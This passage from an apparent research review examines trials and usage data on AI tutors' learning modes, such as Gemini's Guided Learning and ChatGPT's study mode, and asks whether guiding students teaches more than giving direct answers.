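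Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned maths classes to use Guided Learning in half of their lessons from early October to early December 2025 (24 classes) or to continue with normal teaching (24 classes). All the teachers had the same one-day training beforehand, so training alone can't explain a difference between the groups.

The lessons were quite different from a student asking Gemini for help at home. The teacher introduced the topic, then pairs of students shared a tablet or computer, one typing and the other taking notes. Teachers wrote the opening prompts, walked round the room to help, and ended with a class discussion and summary. Accounts were set to Guided Learning throughout.

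Oxford MeasurEd, an education research consultancy, wrote and scored the tests without knowing which group each student was in. Half of the questions covered material from the weeks of the trial, and the rest covered broader maths. Students with Guided Learning scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the comparison group, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

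The estimate depends somewhat on the calculation method. The standard error in this table measures the uncertainty due to chance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the effect.

| Calculation | Students | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final scores alone | 1,637 | 0.216 SD | 0.137 |
| Adjusted for earlier maths and reading scores (the main result) | 1,423 | 0.258 SD | 0.115 |
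| Adjusted for age and gender as well | 1,421 | 0.259 SD | 0.116 |
| Change between the two tests | 1,423 | 0.317 SD | 0.146 |

The interval includes zero when only final scores are compared. But the Guided Learning classes started about 0.17 SD behind, so it is reasonable to adjust for earlier scores, which raises the estimate. The result is moderately good evidence of a benefit.

Drop-out is unlikely to have produced the result. Of the 1,547 students who took the first test, 124 missed the second. The Guided Learning classes kept 93.3% of their students and the others kept 90.7%. This difference is too large to put down to chance, but it could have changed the result only slightly. If the extra 3% or so of students had scored one standard deviation (SD) above or below their classmates, the average would have moved by about 0.03 SD.

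The extra lesson time is a bigger worry. The teachers were asked for 12 hours of Guided Learning, but their classes averaged about 15, and some exceeded 24. An eight-week timetable with four 45-minute maths lessons a week contains 24 hours of maths in total. According to the report, some classes also used Gemini for several hours a week more than requested. Some students may therefore have spent more time on maths as well as learning it differently, and the extra time alone could have improved their scores.

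Students who started ahead also benefited more. The estimated gain was about 0.45 SD for a student who started 1 SD above the average, but only about 0.06 SD for one who started 1 SD below it. Google acknowledges this problem and says it wants students who start behind to gain more. Teachers blamed poor reading for many of the difficulties in class, and some found Gemini's replies too long for weak readers. Yet there was no evidence in the test scores that weaker readers gained less from Guided Learning. Working in pairs might have helped them, since nine teachers described matching a stronger student with a weaker one.

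The gain appeared only in grade 8, where it was about 0.35 SD. Grade 7 students with Guided Learning did slightly worse than their comparison group, by 0.078 SD. The report gives these figures in an appendix and does not explain the difference. Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, so a few unusual classes could have caused it, but schools still have reason to be cautious about expecting the average gain with younger students.

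Even a clear gain could not be attributed to Guided Learning alone. The classes using it also had tablets or computers, pair work, specially prepared lessons and a monitor at each school who helped with technical problems. Students were visibly excited, and some rushed to class. Several teachers said they had learned maths or new explanations from Gemini themselves. Any of these could have raised scores. On the other hand, many teachers taught both kinds of class, and one organised extra lessons for a comparison class to keep it from falling behind, which would have made the difference smaller.

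Google's researchers write that Guided Learning was "not a technological fix" and that teachers' contributions were as essential as Gemini's.

### Converting the gain into years

The gain sounds much larger in Google's public account. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, describes the gain of 0.258 SD in an eight-week trial as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The technical report gives the same conversion, based on published research on typical progress in low- and middle-income countries.

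Those figures depend on a typical student gaining between about 0.15 and 0.21 SD a year, because 0.258 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.7 and 0.258 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 1.2. When normal progress is this slow, even a moderate gain converts to a long period of learning. The students with Guided Learning moved ahead of classmates who were learning very little, but they did not cover a year's syllabus in 15 hours.

The conversion to years of schooling is fragile. The comparison classes' average score rose by only 0.007 SD between the two tests. At that rate, the Guided Learning gain would equal about 37 trial periods, or more than six years of schooling. This result is absurd because the rise was too small and uncertain to divide by, but it does suggest that progress was slow in these schools too.

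Applying the same yearly rates to the effect's whole confidence interval also gives a much wider range than Google quotes, from about six weeks to more than three years of progress. Half of the test covered topics from the trial period, and tests like that usually show larger gains than the broad tests researchers use to measure a year's progress.

Ghahramani gives a still higher figure, 1.8 to 2.5 years, for students who reached the 12-hour target, though a percentile would be harder to misread. The figure comes from an estimate of 0.380 SD, roughly the overall gain divided by the 69% of students who reached the target. This calculation assumes that students who fell short gained nothing, even if they did 11 hours. The report's other estimate, 0.016 SD per hour of use, implies only about 0.19 SD for 12 hours.

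### What the students asked Gemini

Google also analysed 113,344 messages from 7,421 conversations in the Sierra Leone lessons. Students were trying to build understanding or skill in 91.4% of the material and mainly wanted a solution in 5.0%. Gemini asked scaffolding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1%. If these figures are right, Guided Learning behaved as its designers intended far more consistently than the informal tests of 2025 suggested.

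One reason to be careful with the numbers is that another of Google's models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did the labelling. Another is that the researchers gave longer conversations more weight, so a 40-message conversation counted ten times as much as a 4-message one. Students who want a quick answer tend to have short conversations, so they may have sought one in more than 5.0% of conversations.

*Teaching with Gemini* reports that solution-seeking fell from 25.1% in the first week to 10.1% in the second and 1.0% in the eighth, then rose to 6.3% in the last. According to Ghahramani, it fell from 25% in the first week to 10% by the last. The decline was larger than Google announced, but most of it happened within two weeks. Students may have come to value working things out, but they and their teachers may also have learned how the lessons were supposed to go.

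Teachers supplied the opening prompts and watched the room, and students could not switch Guided Learning off, so the decline does not prove Ghahramani's claim that students wanted to understand and not just to get answers. Google's comparison of the 69% of students who reached 12 hours with the 5% or so who typically take up voluntary education technology is misleading for the same reason, because these students were in maths lessons and their teachers decided how that time was used.

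The researchers couldn't connect the conversations to test scores either, because students shared devices. They therefore don't know whether the pairs who got more scaffolding questions learned more. Google plans to examine this in later trials.

### The comparison all three trials lack

None of the three trials compared a learning mode with the same assistant answering normally. OpenAI's comparison group had a search engine, Eedi's had hints or a human tutor, and the comparison classes in Sierra Leone had their usual lessons. Each trial can help a school decide whether to add an AI tutor to what it already does, but none tested whether a student already using ChatGPT would learn more in its learning mode.

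Without a learning mode, an assistant can already explain a topic in simpler words, respond immediately to a student's mistake and continue for as long as the student likes. A learning mode might add a lot to these benefits or very little, and it could reduce them for a student who gives up after a few guiding questions.

The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies to investigate how AI affects how young people learn* (2026) announced independent randomised trials in English secondary schools for spring and summer 2027. In one, the research company Verian will compare Gemini's Guided Learning with usual support for maths homework over six weeks. This trial again has no group using the ordinary assistant. In another, the Behavioural Insights Team will have 14- and 15-year-olds revise science with a guided mode of Gemini or Microsoft Copilot, with the standard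 mode, or without AI. All three groups will take a test without AI one to two weeks later. If pupils using the standard mode do just as well as those using the guided one, guidance is unlikely to explain any gain over revising without AI.

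## Does guiding teach more than answering?

To show that guidance itself caused a gain, a trial must compare a guided group with a second group that gets direct answers from the same model, then test both without AI. The study mode, Eedi and Sierra Leone trials lacked this second group. A third group that studies without AI is also useful, because guidance could beat direct answers and still be no better than working alone.

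The best-known trial with all three groups took place in Turkish high schools, and it produced roughly that result.

### Two versions of GPT-4 in Turkish schools

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand maths students. The students practised problems, then took an exam without AI or any other resources. One group practised without AI, another with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with GPT Tutor. Both assistants used GPT-4, which is now an old model.

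The researchers built GPT Tutor by giving the model written instructions, without retraining it. The instructions, like study mode's, told it to give hints without revealing the answer, but they also contained hints that teachers had designed.

| Group | Practice scores, compared with no AI | Exam scores, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No clear difference |

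These percentages are relative. If students without AI averaged 30 marks out of 100 in both practice and the exam, those with GPT Base would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam. Those with GPT Tutor would have averaged about 68 in practice and around 30 in the exam. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice.

GPT Tutor removed most of the harm, but there is no clear sign that it taught students more than practising alone. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, states that the exam showed no positive effect. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports that the direct comparison between the two assistants favours guidance by a modest 0.18 SD. These results give schools that already let students use ChatGPT for maths practice a reason to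 switch to the guarded version, but they suggest that introducing either assistant where students use no AI would do little for exam results.

The drop from practice to exam was steep even with GPT Tutor, so hints can also replace some of a student's thinking. A good hint on every problem may get a student to the answer without teaching them to find the first step alone. Students who had AI help were also too optimistic about how much they could learn from it, according to Knowledge at Wharton, which is published by the business school where several of the researchers work.

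GPT Tutor withheld answers, but it also had teachers' hints, which gave it better information about each problem than GPT Base had. This makes it harder to tell what protected the students. Some of the 0.18 SD may have come from the hints, in which case an ordinary learning mode, which has none, would help less.

### Later trials of guidance

Guidance did better in a more recent trial with the same three-way design. Andy Tao Li, De Liu and Teng Ye ran it with 583 students on 12 analytics courses at Chinese universities, according to *The Answer Machine*, a blog review of their January 2026 working paper. Some students practised with a search engine and others with standard ChatGPT. The rest used the same model with about 200 words of extra instructions, which told it to break the problem down, supply background knowledge and let the student reach the final answer instead of giving it.

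Students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.14 points higher in practice than those with the search engine, but 4.18 points lower on a paper exam, the same reversal as in Turkey. On the exam, students with the guiding version scored 9.23 points higher than the search group and 13.41 points higher than the standard ChatGPT group. They did better than students without AI, which GPT Tutor's users had not clearly done.

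The guided students also spent about half a minute longer on each problem. In their group, each extra minute of practice was associated with about 4.3 more exam points, so the extra time would account for only about 2 of the 13 points. Among students using standard ChatGPT, longer practice was not reliably associated with exam scores. These figures are second-hand, from a blog that gets the researchers' names wrong in its main text, so they need more caution than the Turkish results. However, this trial appears to be closer to a modern learning mode.

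Contractor and Reyes looked for experiments that randomly assigned learners to different ways of using the same AI tool. They found six: the Turkish trial, one that Gallegos (2026) reports in *Guidance Over Adoption*, and four by teams led by Hou, Kreijkes, Bassner and Franco.

| Experiment | What the guided group had | Effect on later test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hou | A structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 SD |
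| Gallegos | Written guidance on using the assistant | +0.22 SD |
| Bastani | An assistant that withheld answers | +0.18 SD |
| Kreijkes | A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 SD |
| Bassner | A scaffolded tutor | No detectable difference from ChatGPT |
| Franco | Written guidance on using the assistant | No gain |

Guidance helped in four of the six studies, but not all six tested a learning mode. In Gallegos's study, students received advice on how to use an assistant built for an econometrics course at a selective university in Chile. The assistant could still answer as before. Franco's team also gave students written guidance, and those students pasted in fewer questions but did no better in the exam.

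Only two experiments, Bastani's and Bassner's, clearly changed how the assistant taught. One favoured the guiding assistant and the other found no difference. The Chinese trial also favoured the guiding assistant. These results are encouraging, but there are only three trials and the size of the benefit varies a great deal between them.

Advising students also doesn't reliably change what they do. In *Beyond Access*, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) trained one group of statistics students in Tehran to follow six rules, such as asking for reasoning before answers and checking what the model told them. The trained students followed 3.2 of the rules on average, compared with 2.4 for untrained students using the same model. The trained group's scores on quizzes without AI looked promising, but the analysis covered only 37 students. The researchers had also balanced the groups by hand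 rather than assigning students at random, and they moved four students to a different group based on how they had behaved.

*An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (Khurana and Liew, 2026) compared tutor, collaborator and solver modes among only 48 high-school students.

### When ordinary ChatGPT helps

An assistant with no learning mode does not always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment with 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words. Half of the labs used for the sessions allowed any AI tool and provided a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, while the other half banned AI.

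Students in the AI group scored 0.28 SD higher on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and 0.21 SD higher on another a week later. About 70% of them had used AI. The GPT Base result in Turkey was almost the opposite, and the tasks may explain much of the difference. A maths exercise is meant to make the student work out the answer, so an assistant that supplies it removes the practice. A student reading about carbon capture for the first time can ask ChatGPT to explain a term and still have plenty left to learn and write. The Middlebury students also knew they would be tested, and they earned lottery tickets for correct answers.

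How students used ChatGPT also seems to have mattered. The researchers read the conversation logs and found that 61% of users worked with ChatGPT, mainly by asking for explanations, while 9% had it do the work for them and 27% did both. A week later, those who worked with it scored 0.24 SD above the students without AI, and those who had it do the work scored 0.24 SD below them. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, and the group that had ChatGPT do the work contained only about seven people if the trial's two arms were about equal in size. But *Training to Code with Generative AI* (2024), an earlier set of three studies on programming courses, found the same split between students who asked for explanations and students who relied heavily on the model to solve their exercises.

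Contractor and Reyes use a simple model to show how one tool can have both effects. In it, a student's knowledge is

K = (θ_r + τ) · r + θ_w · w

Here r is the student's effort in reading and searching, w is their effort in writing, and θ_r and θ_w are how much each unit of that effort teaches. The term τ is the extra knowledge per unit of research effort from having an AI explain things. The student chooses r and w by weighing the value of knowledge and of a good essay against the effort required. If the student hands the essay to the AI, their own writing and understanding of the topic no longer improve it, so they put less effort into both research and writing.

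In the table, every quantity except τ is 1, as in the researchers' illustrative chart, and τ is 0.5 in the two rows with AI.

| Situation | Research effort r | Writing effort w | Knowledge K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| AI explains, student writes | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| AI explains and writes the essay | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 |

A learning mode is meant to rule out the last row, but it has a drawback if its hints explain less than a plain answer would. Suppose that τ falls from 0.5 to 0.2 with the mode on, and that nobody can delegate the essay. Every student then ends up with a K of 5.88. With the ordinary assistant, students who delegated would have ended up with 3.25, and those who used it well with 7.5. Under these invented numbers, the mode raises the class average only if more than about 38% of students would otherwise have delegated the essay.

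The same calculation suggests why trials can produce different results. Guidance should help most where students are likely to copy answers, as with routine maths homework, and least where they already want explanations. It should also help less if the assistant explains badly.

### Marks for work done with AI

At Middlebury, students who had ChatGPT do the work scored 1.50 SD higher on their essays than students without AI. When they wrote on the same topic without AI a week later, they had lost the whole advantage. Researchers who looked only at the first essay would have been wrong about who was learning most.

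A large trial involving OpenAI can be misread in this way. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) report on 1,053 first-year students of economics, finance and management at Bocconi University in Italy. The students spent 45 minutes on a business case, recommending in up to 180 words how the university's merchandise shop could reach more alumni. Some were given ChatGPT with GPT-4o, some a short training game in causal reasoning, some both, and some neither.

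Access to ChatGPT raised the average mark by 0.86 on a five-point scale, from about 2.1 for students with neither. Students with access had ChatGPT open in another tab while they wrote the recommendations being marked, so they could raise their marks by passing on a good suggestion even if they couldn't have come up with a similar one the next day. The result shows that GPT-4o helped novices produce better work, which is useful for employers to know, but it doesn't show that the students learned any marketing. The trial also used the ordinary ChatGPT assistant, so it provides little evidence about learning modes.

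The training had nearly the reverse effect. Students who had played the game were better at explaining why an idea should work (by about 0.55 SD) and at stating when it might fail (by about 0.85 SD), whether or not they also had ChatGPT. Marks rose for students who had help, but the training alone did not raise them because the marking scheme rewarded conventional recommendations. The trial measured students' reasoning in the same class session, not weeks later. The researchers also assigned whole classes to the four conditions, and with only 13 classes, the estimates are less certain than the number of students suggests.

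OpenAI's summary of the trial, *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), acknowledges that students' final answers show less about what they understand when AI can help them produce polished work.

### What students write after a direct answer

Conversation records show what a student does immediately after a hint or an answer. *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (Abrar, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) analysed 2,214 conversations that 203 students had with ChatGPT while working on programming assignments for an artificial intelligence course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Another AI model, Gemma 4, labelled each of ChatGPT's responses and the student's next message. Its labels matched the researchers' in 82% of cases in a sample of 100.

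A student continued productively if the next message moved the task forward, for example by applying the response or asking a useful follow-up question. The problem stayed unresolved if the student was still confused or asked about the same thing again.

| What ChatGPT did | Student continued productively | Problem stayed unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the student's work | 82.4% | 1.4% |
| Explained, then answered | 79.5% | 2.7% |
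| Wrote code | 78.1% | 5.4% |
| Gave ordered steps | 78.0% | 3.2% |
| Gave a hint | 76.9% | 5.8% |
| Diagnosed a bug | 74.8% | 11.6% |
| Answered with little explanation | 62.7% | 8.9% |

Bare answers did worst, but the other results in the table give little support to a general preference for guiding. Writing the student's code for them did slightly better than giving a hint, and so did explaining the reasoning and then stating the answer. Overall, the type of response was only weakly associated with productive continuation, at 0.078 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

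The responses may not have caused even this weak association. ChatGPT can only check a student's work if the student has done some, so the top row probably contains the students who were already making progress. A student who asks a quick factual question and gets the answer has little reason to write a productive follow-up. The analysis also covers only the next message, so it counts a student who pastes in ChatGPT's code and asks for the next function as continuing productively, even though that student may be unable to write either function in an exam.

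### Worked examples for beginners

Some students learn more from seeing a solution than from being asked for one. A student who has never factorised a quadratic can't get far with "How would you approach this?", and a second question may not help. A beginner who is searching for the next step may have no mental capacity left to notice the method, whereas a worked example removes the search and lets them study how the steps fit together. John Sweller's 1988 article *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* is a standard source for this theory, which Abrar and colleagues also draw on.

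AI-written solutions can teach in this way. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 participants got maths problems with worked solutions from an early version of ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Learning gains were 17% with ChatGPT's solutions and 1.85% with no help. The study had no group that got guiding questions, so it doesn't show whether questions would have taught more.

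The Chinese trial also gives the objection some support. According to *The Answer Machine*, students who already knew more of the course material gained more from the assistant that withheld answers. Cognitive load theory would predict this, because students need background knowledge to use a hint. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a learning mode that only asks questions would widen the gap between strong and weak students, even while it raised the average.

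Defenders of guidance can reply that constant questioning is bad scaffolding, since a beginner may need to see a full solution first. A tutor could solve x² − 7x + 12 = 0 completely, explaining that −3 and −4 multiply to 12 and add up to −7. It could then start x² − 8x + 15 = 0 and let the student finish it. The student would then solve the assigned problem, x² − 5x + 6 = 0, without help.

This reply is consistent with the versions of guidance that did well in trials. The assistant in the Chinese trial withheld the answer but supplied background knowledge, and GPT Tutor had teachers' hints about the specific problem, so neither left students with only questions. Some university teachers have made similar choices for their own courses. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), 19 classes had Socratic coaches that withheld the answer,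 but other assistants explained concepts on request, and one released the answers to a practice exam one at a time with an explanation of each.

Abrar and colleagues' records also suggest that the best response depends on the student's state. When students who were not confused asked conceptual questions, it hardly mattered how ChatGPT responded. It mattered more when the task was overloading students, whose confusion eased after 28.6% of responses that included a hint and 19.8% of those that didn't. When confused students were debugging, problems stayed unresolved after 15.0% of direct answers and 8.3% of other responses. These are again correlations, but they suggest that struggling students don't always need the answer, and many seem to have needed the problem broken into smaller parts.

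To adapt in this way, an assistant must recognise what kind of difficulty the student is having. The learning modes did this poorly in the informal tests of 2025.

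## Do students choose guidance when they can have the answer?

A learning mode can only help students who turn it on and leave it on. In the trials, researchers and teachers mostly made that decision for them, but a student doing homework alone can get a plain answer by switching the mode off or opening another assistant.

Students' choices would show in the share who turn a learning mode on, how long they stay in it, and how often they leave it to get an answer. OpenAI came fairly close to publishing the first of these measures in October 2026, when it released data on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026), more than 180,000 teenagers used study mode in one week. Nearly 1.2 million used Learning Visualizations, a tool for understanding ideas in maths and science.

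InfoCom reports these counts without the total number of teenage users, the length of stay in study mode or the exit rate. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, which covers the same release, doesn't give these figures either. Nearly 1.2 million teenagers used the visualisations, so at least that many used ChatGPT that week, and study mode can have reached no more than about 15% of teenage users. The real share is probably much lower, because many teenagers will have used neither tool.

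Some of the 180,000 may not have chosen study mode. According to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, accounts identified as under 18 get the teen version of ChatGPT by default. KOAA's *ChatGPT for Teens adds study tools, parental controls* reports that in this version parents can turn on study mode for a linked account, and ChatGPT can redirect a student who seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment. It is unclear whether OpenAI counts a redirected student as a study mode user.

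OpenAI's larger figures describe learning in general. Diario TI's *OpenAI cifra en hasta 70 millones las conversaciones semanales de ChatGPT* (2026) reports up to 70 million conversations a week in which people check their knowledge, look for misconceptions or ask for extra exercises. People can do this without study mode, so a small study mode count doesn't mean that few people want help with learning. Americans also send more than 460 million messages a week about homework and schoolwork during the school year, but that total combines requests for hints with requests for finished essays.

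OpenAI's regular usage data, Signals, can't separate those students either. It sorts adult users' messages by subject, and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that tutoring shares a category with how-to advice, which together made up 28.1% of messages in September 2026. Google's figures from Sierra Leone show students' questions shifting towards learning, but they come from teacher-led lessons in which nobody could turn Guided Learning off.

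### Five sets of conversations

*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) examines what students do when an assistant tries to guide them. It analyses 12,650 messages from 500 conversations, 100 from each of five tools. The researchers work at the University of Sydney, and Google partly funded the project with an unrestricted gift.

Four of the tools were optional and had a teaching purpose. The fifth, StudyChat, was an ordinary assistant that students on an artificial intelligence course could use for all their coursework. Abrar and colleagues used the same StudyChat records to study what students write after getting a direct answer.

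| Tool | What it offered | Learning orientation | Scaffolding resistance | Concentration of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrMattTabolism | Guiding questions on metabolism, with answers if pressed | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| DrNucleicAlice | Stricter Socratic questioning on molecular biology, later in the same course | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| MEDS2004 | Practice on past exam questions in medical sciences | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
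| OLiMent | Reflection on progress in an introductory data science course | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| StudyChat | Unrestricted help with coursework | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

All three measures run from 0 to 1. For learning orientation, GPT-5 labels each student message as exploratory or solution-seeking and assigns the label a confidence. The score is the total confidence of the exploratory labels divided by the total confidence of all labels. In one of the paper's examples, a student asks how glycerol becomes glucose (exploratory, 0.66) and then asks for sample exam questions (solution-seeking, 0.86), so the score is 0.66 ÷ (0.66 + 0.86) ≈ 0.43.

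Scaffolding resistance is scored only on replies to a hint, a leading question or similar guidance. A reply scores 0 if the student takes up the guidance, 0.25 if they partly take it up, 0.5 if they sidestep it and 1 if they reject it, for example by demanding the answer. If a tutor gives ten hints and the student takes up six, partly takes up one, sidesteps two and rejects one, the score is (0.25 + 2 × 0.5 + 1) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.23, which is about the average that Kobler and colleagues found.

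One measure, concentration of use, is higher when students do most of their work with a tool in a few weeks. Another compares each student's behaviour in the busiest weeks with their behaviour in quieter ones. It combines signs of panic, blunter questions, late-night use, single-question conversations and a drop in engagement.

### What the students did

Students used most conversations to get answers. Kobler and colleagues classed 66.5% of conversations with the four teaching tools as answer-seeking, 15.5% as exploratory and the rest as mixed. Of the conversations with StudyChat, 92.0% were answer-seeking and 2.0% were exploratory.

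The paper reports that students ignored guidance (49.0%), reworded their question to avoid it (20.8%) or asked outright for the answer (18.3%). It doesn't state what these percentages are shares of, but they are almost certainly shares of the replies that GPT-5 had already classed as resistant, not of all replies. Together they make 88%, which is too high for all replies given the paper's average resistance score of 0.23. Every reply that sidesteps or rejects guidance scores at least 0.5, so at most about 46% of replies could have done either. The classifier's instructions list two other forms of resistance, showing frustration and giving a token reply before asking for the answer, which would account for the remaining 12%.

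Students thus seem to have followed, at least partly, more than half of the guidance they received. This is more encouraging than the paper's claim that they "systematically avoided pedagogical scaffolding" suggests, though it is still a problem that the tutor's hints failed so often.

In the busiest weeks, which fell around assessments, students' messages to the optional tools were 36% to 96% shorter than usual, and signs of panic rose by 1% to 19%. The combined scores for these changes were only 0.13 to 0.20. The timing of use was more uneven. Students did 59.7% of their semester's work with DrNucleicAlice in a single exam week, and 41.1% of their work with OLiMent, the most evenly used optional tool, in one week.

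The sample leaves out conversations of fewer than four messages, so it misses students who asked one question, got a hint and left. It also misses students who never opened the tutor because ChatGPT was quicker. The researchers also sampled by length to make sure long conversations were represented, so the percentages may not describe a typical session.

### What can look like resistance

A classifier can judge a student's motive only from the text of a reply. When a student skips a reflection question and asks about another topic, GPT-5 scores the reply as half a point of resistance. Some of these students are avoiding the work, but others have understood and want to move on, like the Eedi students who saw no reason to explain an answer they had already got right.

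A reworded question is also ambiguous, because the student may be trying to trick the tutor into giving the answer or may be clarifying a question the tutor misunderstood. In another of the paper's examples, a student responds to a hint by asking for a list of steps and again gets half a point, though the student may still have to carry out every step.

Kobler and colleagues' classifier could also label students as ignoring the guidance when they are answering the tutor's question. The instructions they printed give GPT-5 only the first 400 characters of the tutor's message when it judges the student's reply. Tutors often explain something first and ask their question at the end, where it may be cut off.

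Learning orientation has a similar weakness. The student who asked for sample exam questions wanted to practise, but the request counted as solution-seeking. Study mode's designers would encourage that kind of practice. This may explain much of MEDS2004's low score of 0.13, since the tool existed to provide past exam questions, and the researchers accept that students were using it as intended. Their software for detecting homework also flagged 72% of MEDS2004 conversations as assignment-related, while human raters found this in 7%.

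The human checks on resistance were better. GPT-5's ratings matched a person's exactly in 63% of conversations and came within one point on a five-point scale in 91%. Two people's ratings matched exactly in 60%. But both people had helped write the paper, so they probably had the same idea of what resistance looks like. Their agreement with GPT-5 can't show that a student who changed the subject was unwilling to think.

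The score also misses some refusals, because a student who gets fed up with questions and closes the window sends no reply for GPT-5 to classify.

### An assistant that hardly ever guides

StudyChat students scored 0.22 for resistance, almost the same as the 0.23 average for the teaching tools. Kobler and colleagues take this as a sign that students avoid guidance whatever the system, but StudyChat offered very little guidance, so its score may not show that students were avoiding it.

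In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) sorted 14,637 of StudyChat's replies to 203 students by how much of the task each reply did for the student. StudyChat ran on GPT-4o-mini, and its only system instruction was to be a helpful assistant.

| Type of reply | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Gave a complete solution to the task | 55.2% |
| Explained an approach for the student to apply | 40.3% |
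| Pointed to a relevant idea or the place of an error | 0.3% |
| Asked the student to reason or try | 2.0% |
| Gave no real help with the task | 2.2% |

Only 2.3% of replies were hints or prompts to think. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini classified the replies, and it matched human labels about three quarters of the time. It most often erred by labelling a full solution as an explanation, so the true share of complete solutions was probably above 55%. The model is old and a newer assistant might behave differently, but these figures are consistent with how companies train assistants to answer first.

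Students who never ask an ordinary assistant for guidance will hardly ever see any, so a record full of answers doesn't show that they turned guidance down. Students also asked for more than solutions. After an explanation, their next message was a conceptual question 40.5% of the time. After a complete solution, the most common next message was a request for the assistant to write something else, at 29.7%. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the replies caused this difference, because students who want to understand something tend to ask for explanations in the first place.

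The average level of help a student received added almost nothing to predictions of later exam scores once earlier marks and the student's types of question were taken into account. Nearly all the replies gave a lot of help, so the data could hardly have shown the effect of giving more hints.

### Homework mode in computer science courses

In another study, more than half of conversations took place in a guiding mode. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) covers 589 users of a GPT-4 course assistant at the Colorado School of Mines, who started 12,060 conversations in three computer science courses in spring 2024. Four of the five authors list an affiliation with HiTA AI, the company behind the assistant.

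The assistant had three modes. Homework mode gave hints instead of answers, practice mode produced exercises, and general mode handled everything else. Students chose a mode by selecting the matching course documents. Homework mode accounted for 53.79% of all conversations and 68.40% of those in the introductory course.

These figures are weak evidence that students preferred hints. The assistant compared each question with the homework stored in its database, and if a student asked a homework question in another mode, it advised them to switch. The designers also intended it to give hints for any question it identified as homework, so students could not rely on general mode to get the answer. Students could still have asked ChatGPT, but those conversations would not appear in the data.

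Liu and colleagues don't separate students who chose homework mode from those who switched to it after a reminder, so their count of homework-mode conversations may overstate how often students sought out hints. For example, if students brought 100 homework questions to the assistant, chose homework mode for 20 and switched after a reminder for another 40, the count would be 60, although they had sought out hints for only 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that beginners may be more willing to accept an approach that makes them think, but also that the introductory course may just have had harder homework.

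Practice mode had no such reminder, and students used it less than either of the other two modes. This is slightly better evidence of what they do unprompted, though a student with an assignment due has more reason to open the homework documents than to ask for extra exercises.

The assistant also ended a reply with a question of its own in about 11% of the sampled conversations. Students answered about 46% of these questions in the introductory course and ignored around 70% in the two more advanced courses. The questions often came after the assistant had already helped, so students lost nothing by ignoring them, whereas a student who refuses a hint still doesn't have the answer.

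### Why students might want the answer

Students might skip guidance because they are short of time, don't know a learning mode exists, find that the tutor asks poor questions, or have thought about it and want the answer. A company or teacher would need to respond differently to each reason, and the evidence is stronger for some reasons than for others.

Deadlines affect when students use these tools. Use of the Sydney tools was heavily concentrated in a few weeks, and Liu and colleagues found that activity usually peaked before midterm and final exams. Students on the operating systems course used the assistant little for most of the semester, then asked more than 600 questions at the peak.

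It is less certain that deadlines are why students want answers. Heavy use before an exam can be sensible revision, especially with a tool full of past exam questions. Use of StudyChat had no large spikes during the semester, yet answer-seeking made up a larger share of its conversations than of conversations with the four optional tools combined. StudyChat's students had regular assignments, so they may have been under steadier time pressure. But if pressure before exams were the whole explanation, StudyChat should have had a larger share of exploratory conversations than the optional tools combined, and its share was much smaller.

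One possible reason so few people turn on study mode or Claude's Learning skill is that they don't know about them. Users now have to find the Learning skill in a directory. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, and comes from students in Colorado who made heavy use of the mode that the assistant pointed out to them and less use of the one it didn't. A better test would be to ask students whether they had heard of study mode, or to tell a random half of them about it. The students who resisted the Sydney tutors had already opened one, so they must have had another reason.

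*AI is changing how students learn* (McQuiston, 2025) describes a University of Southern California survey of 1,000 American college students. Most used AI for what the researchers call executive help, meaning quick solutions with little effort. Students whose professors encouraged them to use AI thoughtfully were significantly more likely to use it for instrumental help, such as clarifying a concept or building a skill.

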